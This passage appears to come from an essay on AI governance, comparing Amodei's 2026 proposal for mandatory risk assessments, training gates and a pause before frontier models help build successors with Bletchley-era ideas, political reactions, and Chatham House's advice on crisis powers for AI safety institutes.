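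In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Participants at Bletchley had already discussed government testing and "gates" before release. Amodei's plan is stricter because it also covers training, and it adds a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". Critics on the other side of politics had raised the same suspicion of company influence about Bletchley.

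A few months before the July incidents, Chatham House (2026) recommended that governments give AI safety and security institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, with trigger conditions defined in advance and tools for shutting down a model. It also advised officials and experts to prepare ways of explaining an AI crisis that would win public support for a response. This advice assumes that an incident will attract attention by itself, and that earlier preparation affects what governments do with that attention. In the United States, the attention has so far led to a task force, but the president still opposes the kind of law that Amodei proposed.
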